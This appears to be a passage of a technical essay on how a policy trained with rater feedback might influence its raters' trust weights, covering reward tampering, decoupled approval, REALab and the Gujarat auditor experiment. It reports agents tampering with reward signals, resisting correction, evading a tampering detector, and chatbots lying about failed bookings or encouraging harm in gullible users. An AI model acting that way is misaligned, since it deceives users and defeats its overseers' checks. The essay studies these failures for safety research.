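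Suppose a rater is reliable with probability 0.5, and that half the available checks are easy and half are hard. A reliable rater passes 90% of both kinds. An unreliable rater passes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. The estimator applies Bayes' rule with the overall rates, 90% and 60%, and ignores difficulty. The first check raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 if the rater passes and lowers it to 0.2 if the rater fails.

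If the estimator draws checks at random, the rater passes with probability 0.75, and the expected estimate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, whatever the policy does. If the policy can send the rater only easy checks, the rater passes with probability 0.9, and the expected estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so this estimator is riggable. The error grows with more checks. Easy checks cannot distinguish the two kinds of rater, but after 18 passes in 20 easy checks, a typical result for either kind, the estimate is about 0.99.

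An estimator that takes difficulty into account uses the right pass rates for each kind of check:

| Check | Chance of a pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 60% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The estimator is uninfluenceable, at least if the policy cannot change the raters, because a rater's reliability is a fact about the environment. Uninfluenceable processes are unriggable, so the expected estimate no longer depends on which check the policy chooses. The policy still controls how much the estimator learns, and if it sends only easy checks, the estimate stays at 0.5.

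That matters when a small change in the estimate can cause a large change in the weight. Suppose the developer drops any rater whose estimated reliability falls below 0.4, much as OpenAI dropped annotators for InstructGPT who agreed with its researchers too rarely. This rater has a 40% chance of being dropped after a hard check and no chance after an easy one. The policy can therefore protect the rater even though it cannot change the expected estimate. An unriggable estimate guarantees an unriggable trust weight only if the weight is a linear function of the estimate.

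A further problem arises if the policy has learned something about the rater that the estimator has not. The expected estimate of 0.5 is an average over reliable and unreliable raters. If the policy has learned that this rater is unreliable, it can predict that a hard check will lower the estimate to about 0.31 on average and that an easy one will leave it unchanged. The estimator could treat a long run of easy checks as evidence that the policy has learned this, but it would then need an accurate model of how the policy chooses checks, and training keeps changing the policy. Separating the estimator from the policy makes this difference in knowledge possible. It does not arise for Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which uses one prior both to learn its reward and to choose its actions.

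Random checks avoid all of these problems, provided the estimator draws them from a pool that the policy didn't write.

### The paths from policy to trust weight

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses questions like these with *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it maximises, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. If no path of solid arrows leads from the decision to a circle, the decision cannot affect that variable. If there is a path, the decision might affect it, but the diagram cannot prove that it does, because the effect could be zero.

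For trust weights, the diagram begins with a square for the policy. An arrow runs from it to a circle for the outputs, from the outputs to the raters' scores, and from the scores to a diamond for the reward. The raters' reliability is a circle with an arrow into the scores, and the current trust weights are a circle with an arrow into the reward. These diagrams may not contain loops, so the next round of training needs its own set of shapes, including new trust weights that lead to a new reward. The policy may be able to reach those new weights in several ways:

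| Path from the policy to the next trust weights | How it can shift them |
|---|---|
| Policy → outputs → scores → trust weights | The estimator compares raters on the policy's own outputs, and some raters look better on some outputs |
| Policy → outputs → choice of checks → trust weights | The policy avoids situations that would expose a rater |
| Policy → outputs → raters → scores → trust weights | The outputs change the raters themselves |
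| Policy → outputs → scores → reward → trust weights | Training adjusts the weights to raise the reward (a path that developers may try to block with stop-gradients) |
| Policy → estimator's code or records → trust weights | A policy that can use a computer edits them |

Huang and colleagues' reliability scores have none of these arrows, because they finish estimating the scores before they start training the policy. Ghasemi and Crowley's estimator has the arrow from the policy's outputs to the choice of what to check, because it checks whatever the policy has just done.

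A path from the policy to the trust weights lets the policy change them, but an incentive to change them also requires a path from the weights to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, choosing the decision's effect on X separately from its other effects would change the expected reward. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to the reward. The definition excludes side effects, so an agent may change X every time without having an incentive to do so.

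A developer can therefore remove the policy's influence by cutting the arrows that lead into the next trust weights, or can change the objective so that the policy gains nothing from influencing them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will hold against increasingly capable agents, which may find a way around most defences, so they concentrate on changing the objective.

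### Removing the incentive but not the path

Their test case is a gridworld in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. It can visit the user, who corrects the reward function, or step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Trust weights are like these switches because they also determine how much reward an outcome gets.

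In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent evaluates its whole future by the reward function it has now. If Θ_t is the settings of the reward function at time t, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future states S_t, while this one maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). A policy trained this way would value all its future answers at the current trust weights. In the earlier example, a policy could answer honestly during sampling to shift all the trust to lenient rater B, then flatter for a reward of 1. Because the current weights are equal, the policy would value that later flattery at 0.5 and honesty at 0.75, so it would prefer to stay honest.

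The result depends on how the agent predicts its own future behaviour. If it expects later changes to the reward function to change what it does, it has an incentive to prevent them. In the gridworld, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. With B's weight at 0.8, a policy of this kind earns 0.8 by flattering and expects to earn only 0.66, as scored by today's weights, if a correction later makes it honest, so it has an incentive to keep B's unreliability from being discovered. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present reward function, even though it won't, has no incentive to prevent or cause a change. In the gridworld, this agent accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds.

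Both results assume that the reward settings affect nothing except the agent's reward and behaviour. Trust weights may not meet this condition. If a developer also pays raters according to their weights, changing the weights may affect how carefully the raters work, which gives the policy another incentive to influence the weights.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' other solution is uninfluenceable reward learning, which they define as learning whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning unriggable. In one form, the agent maximises the true but unknown reward and treats people's feedback purely as evidence about it. The only incentive left is to make the feedback more informative, though an agent might do that by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user. This approach also needs a correct account of how the feedback arises,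 and the estimator that ignored difficulty is an example of what can go wrong without one. The designer has to supply this account, because the agent never sees the true reward and so can't learn the account from its data.

The other form replaces the actual reward function with the one that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging the message. For trust weights, the developer could test the raters on the outputs of an older, frozen model. If the tests really use only those outputs, and the policy cannot change the raters or the records, the policy has neither a way to influence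 the weights nor an incentive to try. The drawback is that a new policy may produce persuasive mistakes that the older model never made, and the weights would not reflect how the raters handle them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat these designs as special cases of one method. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say what its value should be and manipulating it could easily do harm. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. To calculate this reward, the designer sets the variable to the value it would have had under some default action. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the variable at its present value, and the counterfactual method uses its value under a default policy. Decoupled approval, in which raters judge an action other than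 the one taken, also fits this method.

In the demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river without penalty. An ordinary agent pushes the person. When the person's position is treated as the delicate variable and frozen at "on the path", the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent uses the short way.

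Experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects that unfold over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Trust weights are a fairly easy case because the developer has recorded the raters' scores and can recompute the reward with any weights, as long as the weights didn't affect the scores.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to disturb it. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system in which users' tastes were the delicate variable. Their objective slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

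Trust weights can be just as unstable. The earlier estimator, which puts all its trust in the rater closer to an expert's scores, is an example. With equal weights, the policy answers honestly, which makes B look more accurate and gives B all the trust. The policy then flatters, which reveals B's errors and moves all the trust to A. That makes the policy honest again, and the trust returns to B. The weights keep switching between the raters even though the policy never had an incentive to move them.

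### Cannot, has no incentive to, has not learned to

A developer who reports that a policy does not influence its trust weights may mean that the policy *cannot* affect them, *has no incentive* to, or *has not learned* to. These claims need different evidence. "Cannot" is a claim about the whole system, and a single unnoticed arrow in the diagram can make it false. "Has no incentive" is a claim about the training objective, and the policy may still affect the weights as a side effect, as in the swings between A and B. "Has not learned" describes one policy at one point in training.

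Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw a related distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive can be present without being revealed, and a change in the training method can then reveal it.

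Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The agent learned only from the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, and agents trained with a standard method almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its current reward. Agents that had cooperated earlier had higher rewards when they were compared, so the selection favoured them.

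Giving up some reward now to shift the trust weights later has the same structure. Training on single replies, each scored at the current weights, gives the policy no credit for later weights. But suppose a developer trains ten policies, each with its own trust estimator, and keeps the one with the highest reward. That choice favours runs in which trust happened to move towards generous raters, which restores the incentive that each policy's training had excluded. Comparing all ten at the same fixed weights would avoid this. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the reward it had given up earlier. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

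A short-sighted method can go wrong even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and had it count only the current reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It then wrongly attributed the higher rewards to its current action.

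*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied short-sighted training to language models. In one test, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which a trivial program could pass. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and the model trained this way wrote more demanding tests and better code. The incentive to write easy tests can return if the overseer bases that judgement on how things turned out. The method also doesn't stop a model from flattering a rater within a single reply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that acquired some other goal elsewhere in its training might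 still manipulate its evaluation.

Such a model would have to act through an existing path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally and proves that this requires a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to something the agent values. This result supports relying on the absence of a path from the policy to the trust weights, whatever the policy's goals are. The absence of a path from the weights to the training reward offers less protection, because a policy with its own goals may value the weights for other reasons.

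Finding out whether a policy has learned to use a path of influence takes an experiment. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives language-model agents a permitted shortcut, which helps with the task in one version and is useless in another, so that any difference in behaviour reflects the shortcut's usefulness. A developer could test for influence on trust in the same way, by letting the policy choose which items a lenient rater judges. In half the runs the results would change the rater's weight, in the other half the weight would stay fixed, and the policy would be told which applied. If the policy chose easy items more often when the weight could change, it would have learned to protect the rater's weight. If it didn't, the result would apply only to that policy in those conditions, and the developer would have to repeat the test after further training.

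## How a policy can affect the raters and the feedback they give

A policy can affect a trust estimator even if the developer gives the estimator its own objective and keeps its code and records out of the policy's reach. The estimator learns about raters from their judgements, and raters form those judgements by reading the policy's replies. A reply can mislead the person judging it, and repeated interactions can change what that person later counts as a good answer. A policy can also learn to recognise people who are easy to please and treat them differently.

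### Replies that hide what went wrong

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to book flights, hotels, restaurants and events for simulated users. The booking tool always returned an error, which the users could not see. The users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, try to talk the user out of the trip, or keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

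A lie like this can also distort a trust estimate. Suppose four raters see only the chat and give the false confirmation 0.9, while a fifth also sees the tool's error message and gives it 0. An estimator that relies on agreement will give the fifth rater the lowest weight. Using checks instead will give that rater the highest weight, provided that whoever wrote the check saw the error message, but it will also lower the weights of four people who judged sensibly from what they could see. Showing those four the error message would help more than changing their weights.

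### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem, in which an action changes its own score. The Alignment Newsletter illustrates it with an assistant that learns from a file of its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant overwrites the file with top ratings, ordinary training reinforces the overwriting, because it uses the false ratings as the score for that action.

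In decoupled approval, the policy carries out one action and gets feedback on another. The feedback is *approval*, a judgement of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the policy only has to maximise the approval of its next action. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy observes the situation s.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same probabilities: an action a to carry out and a query k to ask about.
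3. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. It receives a score for k.
5. Training changes the policy's parameters θ by α · score · ∇ log π(k | s), where π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k and α is the step size. A high score makes k more likely.

Ordinary training on approval is the same except that k is always the action just taken.

The proof that this works assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. The score is then δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the rater's real approval and c is the corruption, which depends on what the policy did but not on what it asked about. Leaving out α, the average update is

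E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second term splits into a product because the policy drew a and k independently. The last factor of that product is zero because probabilities add up to one, so a change that makes some actions more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. The rest is the average update the policy would have received without tampering.

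For example, suppose honest work earns an approval of 1, while tampering earns 0 but adds 5 to every score. A policy that does each half the time will meet four cases equally often:

| Action taken | Action queried | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 5 |

Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, so it compares a score of 1 for honest work with a 5 for tampering and favours tampering. Decoupled training uses all four rows. Honest work then averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, which preserves the true gap of 1. A single update can still push the policy toward tampering, as when tampering scores 5, but updates that give honest work a 6 are equally frequent and outweigh it.

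The gap disappears if the corruption depends on the query. For example, a policy might use flattery instead of tampering, and a flattering answer might put the rater in a mood to add 5 to other flattering answers but nothing to honest ones. An honest query then always scores 1. A flattering query scores 5 if the policy has just flattered the rater and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 5p if the policy flatters with probability p. Once p is above 0.2, decoupled training favours flattery, and each increase in flattery raises its average score further. Below 0.2, decoupled training reduces flattery, whereas ordinary training would compare 5 with 1 and favour flattery from the start.

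Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest that the method might still work if the policy rarely chooses these actions, but they leave the proof to later work. In the example, the method does work below 20%.

Decoupling does not protect against a rater who already prefers flattery, because that rater scores flattery at 5 whatever the policy has just done. The method assumes that the rater's approval is accurate and only prevents the policy's actions from corrupting it. With a chatbot, the rater also has to read the queried reply to judge it, so a persuasive falsehood can mislead the rater even if the policy never sends it to a user.

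A shift in trust weights also changes the scores of different actions by different amounts. For example, moving trust to the lenient rater B raises the score for flattery and lowers the score for honesty. Under decoupled training, the policy gets no credit for an action merely because that action moves the weights towards B. But if the weights move towards B for any reason, the policy will learn to flatter from the resulting scores.

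### Tampering in a simulated world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world for testing such methods. Most simulations deliver the reward to the agent through a channel that it cannot alter. In REALab, the agent has to read the reward from the distance between two movable blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later readings in that episode.

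Uesato and colleagues tested several agents on a task in which small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the displayed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
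|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with the true reward delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

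The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that baseline.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval, with or without decoupling. An agent that maximises the approval of its next action has no reason to walk over to the blocks. It tampered only when the blocks lay on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed the incentive even then. Decoupling therefore adds more when a policy often comes across chances to tamper during its ordinary work, as a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings does in every conversation.

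The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent trained without it. But another agent, trained with the detector's penalty, learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, nudging each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without the detector ending the episode.

These experiments don't test whether people can give good approval, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. People would have to judge actions whose results they never see. But decoupling requires little of them in one respect, as Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter. A rater judging a proposal to overwrite the ratings file needs only to see that it wouldn't help the user, not that it would corrupt the feedback.

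Shah's main reservation is that each episode started with the blocks back in place. Decoupling stops training from reinforcing tampering, but it doesn't stop the policy from trying it, and a single attempt could do permanent damage. Raters can't be reset after they interact with the policy, so the method suits them best when each interaction has a small effect.

### Singling out users who are easy to please

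When users rate their own conversations, each reply usually has only one rater. Suppose every user has the tastes of either A or B, and the probability that the current user has B's tastes, given the policy's evidence, is q. The calculation from the two-rater example then applies with q in place of the trust weight, so flattery gives the policy a higher expected reward once q passes 0.69.

If 2% of users are like B and nothing distinguishes them, the policy does best by staying honest with everyone. To raise q from 2% to 69%, it needs a clue that is about 110 times as common among the B's as among the A's. With a perfect clue, it can flatter the B's and be honest with the A's. The average rating then rises only from 0.894 to 0.902, which a developer watching overall satisfaction could easily miss.

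Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to do this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who wanted help with problems such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal. Another model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

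Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares.

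The profiles might have made this too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with gameable users making up half the population:

- When only the user's favourite colour differed, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than with the gullible profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.
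- When there was no profile and the users' messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell users apart in a single turn but managed it with two.
- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model had to find out from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

When half the users are gameable, a clue needs to be only about 2.25 times as common among the B's for flattery to be worthwhile in the example above. These variants therefore show that a model can use quite arbitrary clues, but not that it could use weak ones to find gameable users when they are only 2% of all users.

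Lowering a gameable user's trust weight may not help much, because no other rater's score offsets theirs in that conversation. A smaller weight shrinks the advantage of flattery without reversing it. If the policy starts out flattering a B half the time and β is 10, as in the earlier calculation, training at full weight raises flattery to about 98%. Training at a quarter of the weight raises it to about 73%, and only a weight of zero leaves it at 50%. The estimator would also need to identify the users who are like B, and most users probably rate too few replies for that.

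Paid annotators are harder to target because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues therefore expect it to learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model and rate its answers, since the conversation reveals information about them. This is a reason not to have people rate replies to their own prompts, besides the bias that Shapira and colleagues suspect. Keeping raters' identities and trust weights out of the policy's input also makes individual raters harder to target.

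### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict threshold, and they also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the filter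 had access to the tool's errors and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

The filter missed many of these subtler replies. In the conversations about addiction and other personal problems, it removed most of the clearly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them by generalizing from the borderline examples that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. This is expected if the harmful behaviour depends on clues that the test prompts lack. A trust estimator that tests raters only on an older model's replies can similarly miss targeted flattery.

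Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all these users were simulated and that some of the set-ups were artificial. Their results show that a model can learn to target a small group under this kind of training, but not how often this happens in products. They found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters when all the users were gameable. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Those annotators were not the models' users, so the study supports the claim about misleading replies but not the one about targeting.

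### What OpenAI said about users' ratings

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company uses ratings from real users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In its later, fuller account, OpenAI gives the ratings a smaller role. They were one of several changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says users' feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that this probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

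OpenAI had seen the model's memory of a user sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. Memory could give a model the kind of clue that Williams and colleagues put in their profiles. But OpenAI did not report in either of its statements that the model singled out particular users, so the episode is better evidence that ordinary ratings reward agreement than that a deployed model has learned to target people.

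The results of OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. The company said it would add such tests and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could help with flattery that users come to regret. But long-term satisfaction also depends on what users want by then, which the model may have influenced.

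### When the rater's standards change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a model in which a person's state of mind θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. All his ratings are sincere. If the AI adds them up as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so converting him is the best policy for any plan longer than two steps.

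A longer planning horizon can therefore give a policy an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of cases in which the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a policy that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Short horizons reward clickbait, which gets a good immediate response but makes people lose faith in the recommendations. Only a system with a longer horizon will account for that loss of faith. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce this kind of harmful influence while encouraging another.

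Looking only one step ahead also doesn't remove the incentive if the rating comes after the influence. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to judging an interaction by the person's final state of mind, because raters compare replies after reading them. By that measure, converting Bob is rewarded immediately, because he is already a believer when he gives the rating.

Kumar and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which a personal assistant gets its user hooked on games. The user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. Decoupled approval would help only if the games made the user rate everything the assistant might do more generously. If they mainly make the user want more games, the corruption favours the action that caused it, as in the flattery example.

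Judging everything by the person's original standards will keep Bob believing in conspiracy theories if he already believes in them when training begins, even if he would later have changed his mind. It can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there.

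They compare eight objectives, including one that accepts a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Each objective either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice. In the example of Bob, the cautious objective allows only doing nothing.

The same difficulty arises in choosing which standards the trust estimator should use to judge a rater. Bob after his conversion and a rater who has learned something true from the policy will both look unreliable if the estimator compares them with their original standards, and both will look reliable if it compares them with their present ones. Checks can tell the two cases apart only on questions of fact, and ratings alone won't show whether a change of preference was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that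 the AI's influence in an example can seem welcome if the story is changed but the mathematics stays the same.

Consistency tests can reveal a change in a rater's standards only if they compare ratings from before and after the change. Someone who rates the same reply twice in one afternoon may give the same answer both times, even if weeks of using the policy have changed their standards. Agreement between raters is even less helpful if most of the panel's standards have changed, because the raters whose standards haven't will then look unreliable. A developer could look for such a shift by having experienced raters and newcomers judge the same archived replies. A gap between the groups would be a reason to investigate, although experience can also make raters better at the job.

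### Shifts that come from working conditions

Raters' standards might also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that long exposure to distressing material and other strains of the job could lead annotators to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and strong validation. The paper's evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it claims no direct evidence that strain has altered the preferences used in RLHF.

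Suppose the hypothesis is true, 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise choose that reply half the time, they would now choose it 53% of the time overall, giving it a lead of about 0.12 in the reward model. With β at 10, that small lead would raise the policy's use of the comforting reply from 50% to about 77%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for this kind of work.

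As with any shared bias, adding raters would not remove the shift. Raters in the same workplace may also tend to judge alike. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't make the shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to measure accurately. An estimator that treats the 1,000 as independent will greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its trust weights.

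The paper makes several falsifiable predictions. One is that raters should prefer validating replies more strongly as they see more distressing content. Only a company with records of individual raters could test this. Another is that models affected by the bias should offer more validation on subjects such as trauma and loneliness, with little change on neutral questions. Outsiders can test this, but finding the pattern would not prove that the bias caused it, because a company might have designed its model to behave this way.

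It would count against the hypothesis if raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, instructions and model versions, and it would support the hypothesis if they drifted with raters' workload or exposure to distressing material. The policy could conceivably add to the strain, since raters read its replies all day, but that is a further conjecture. To test it, a developer would need to vary which policy's replies the raters see while keeping the topics and working conditions the same.

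## What auditing shows about independence from the party being judged

Raters may also lean towards whoever hires and pays them. Company auditors face this problem too. Investors rely on them to check a company's accounts, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Accountants have written detailed rules to protect auditors' judgement. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested what happens when the audited business neither chooses nor pays its auditor.

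### Independence of mind and in appearance

ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) contains the accounting profession's international code, which divides independence into two parts. *Independence of mind* means that auditors reach their conclusions free of influences that compromise professional judgement. *Independence in appearance* means that they avoid circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think an auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

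An auditor may be more or less impartial than they appear. A partner who owns shares in a client might still judge its accounts fairly, but an outsider would have good reason to doubt it. Another partner might favour the client despite having no visible tie to it.

Outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so the rules mostly govern circumstances. The code names five kinds of threat:

| Threat | What could distort the judgement | Example |
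|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | An auditor owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | Relying on one's own earlier work, or a colleague's | A partner who led an audit later reviews its quality |
| Advocacy | Promoting the client's position | An auditor argues the client's case in a tax dispute |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | A reviewer is married to someone on the audit team |
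| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure | A reviewer reports to the partner whose audit is under review |

An auditor who finds a serious threat to their independence must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard or turn down the work. Some rules leave auditors little choice. Members of an audit team may not own shares in the client, and a firm may not reward a key audit partner for selling other services to that partner's client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees, the firm must tell the company's board and explain its safeguards.

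Clear rules don't guarantee that auditors will follow them. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein describe partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers who held investments in companies the firm audited. The standards plainly forbade this, and the partners knew that regulators would be looking closely at their investments, but few of them complied.

The 15% rule also shows that the code still lets clients pay their auditors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's problems to organisations hiring, paying and even firing their own auditors. The American accountants' institute accepts that this creates pressure, but argues that auditors can still be independent enough for people to rely on their work.

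### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required some of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

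Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

In practice, plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. Plants preferred auditors known for leniency, so being lenient helped auditors win business.

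The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
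3. **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges did not audit plants of this kind, so they had no business to win from them.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

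Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

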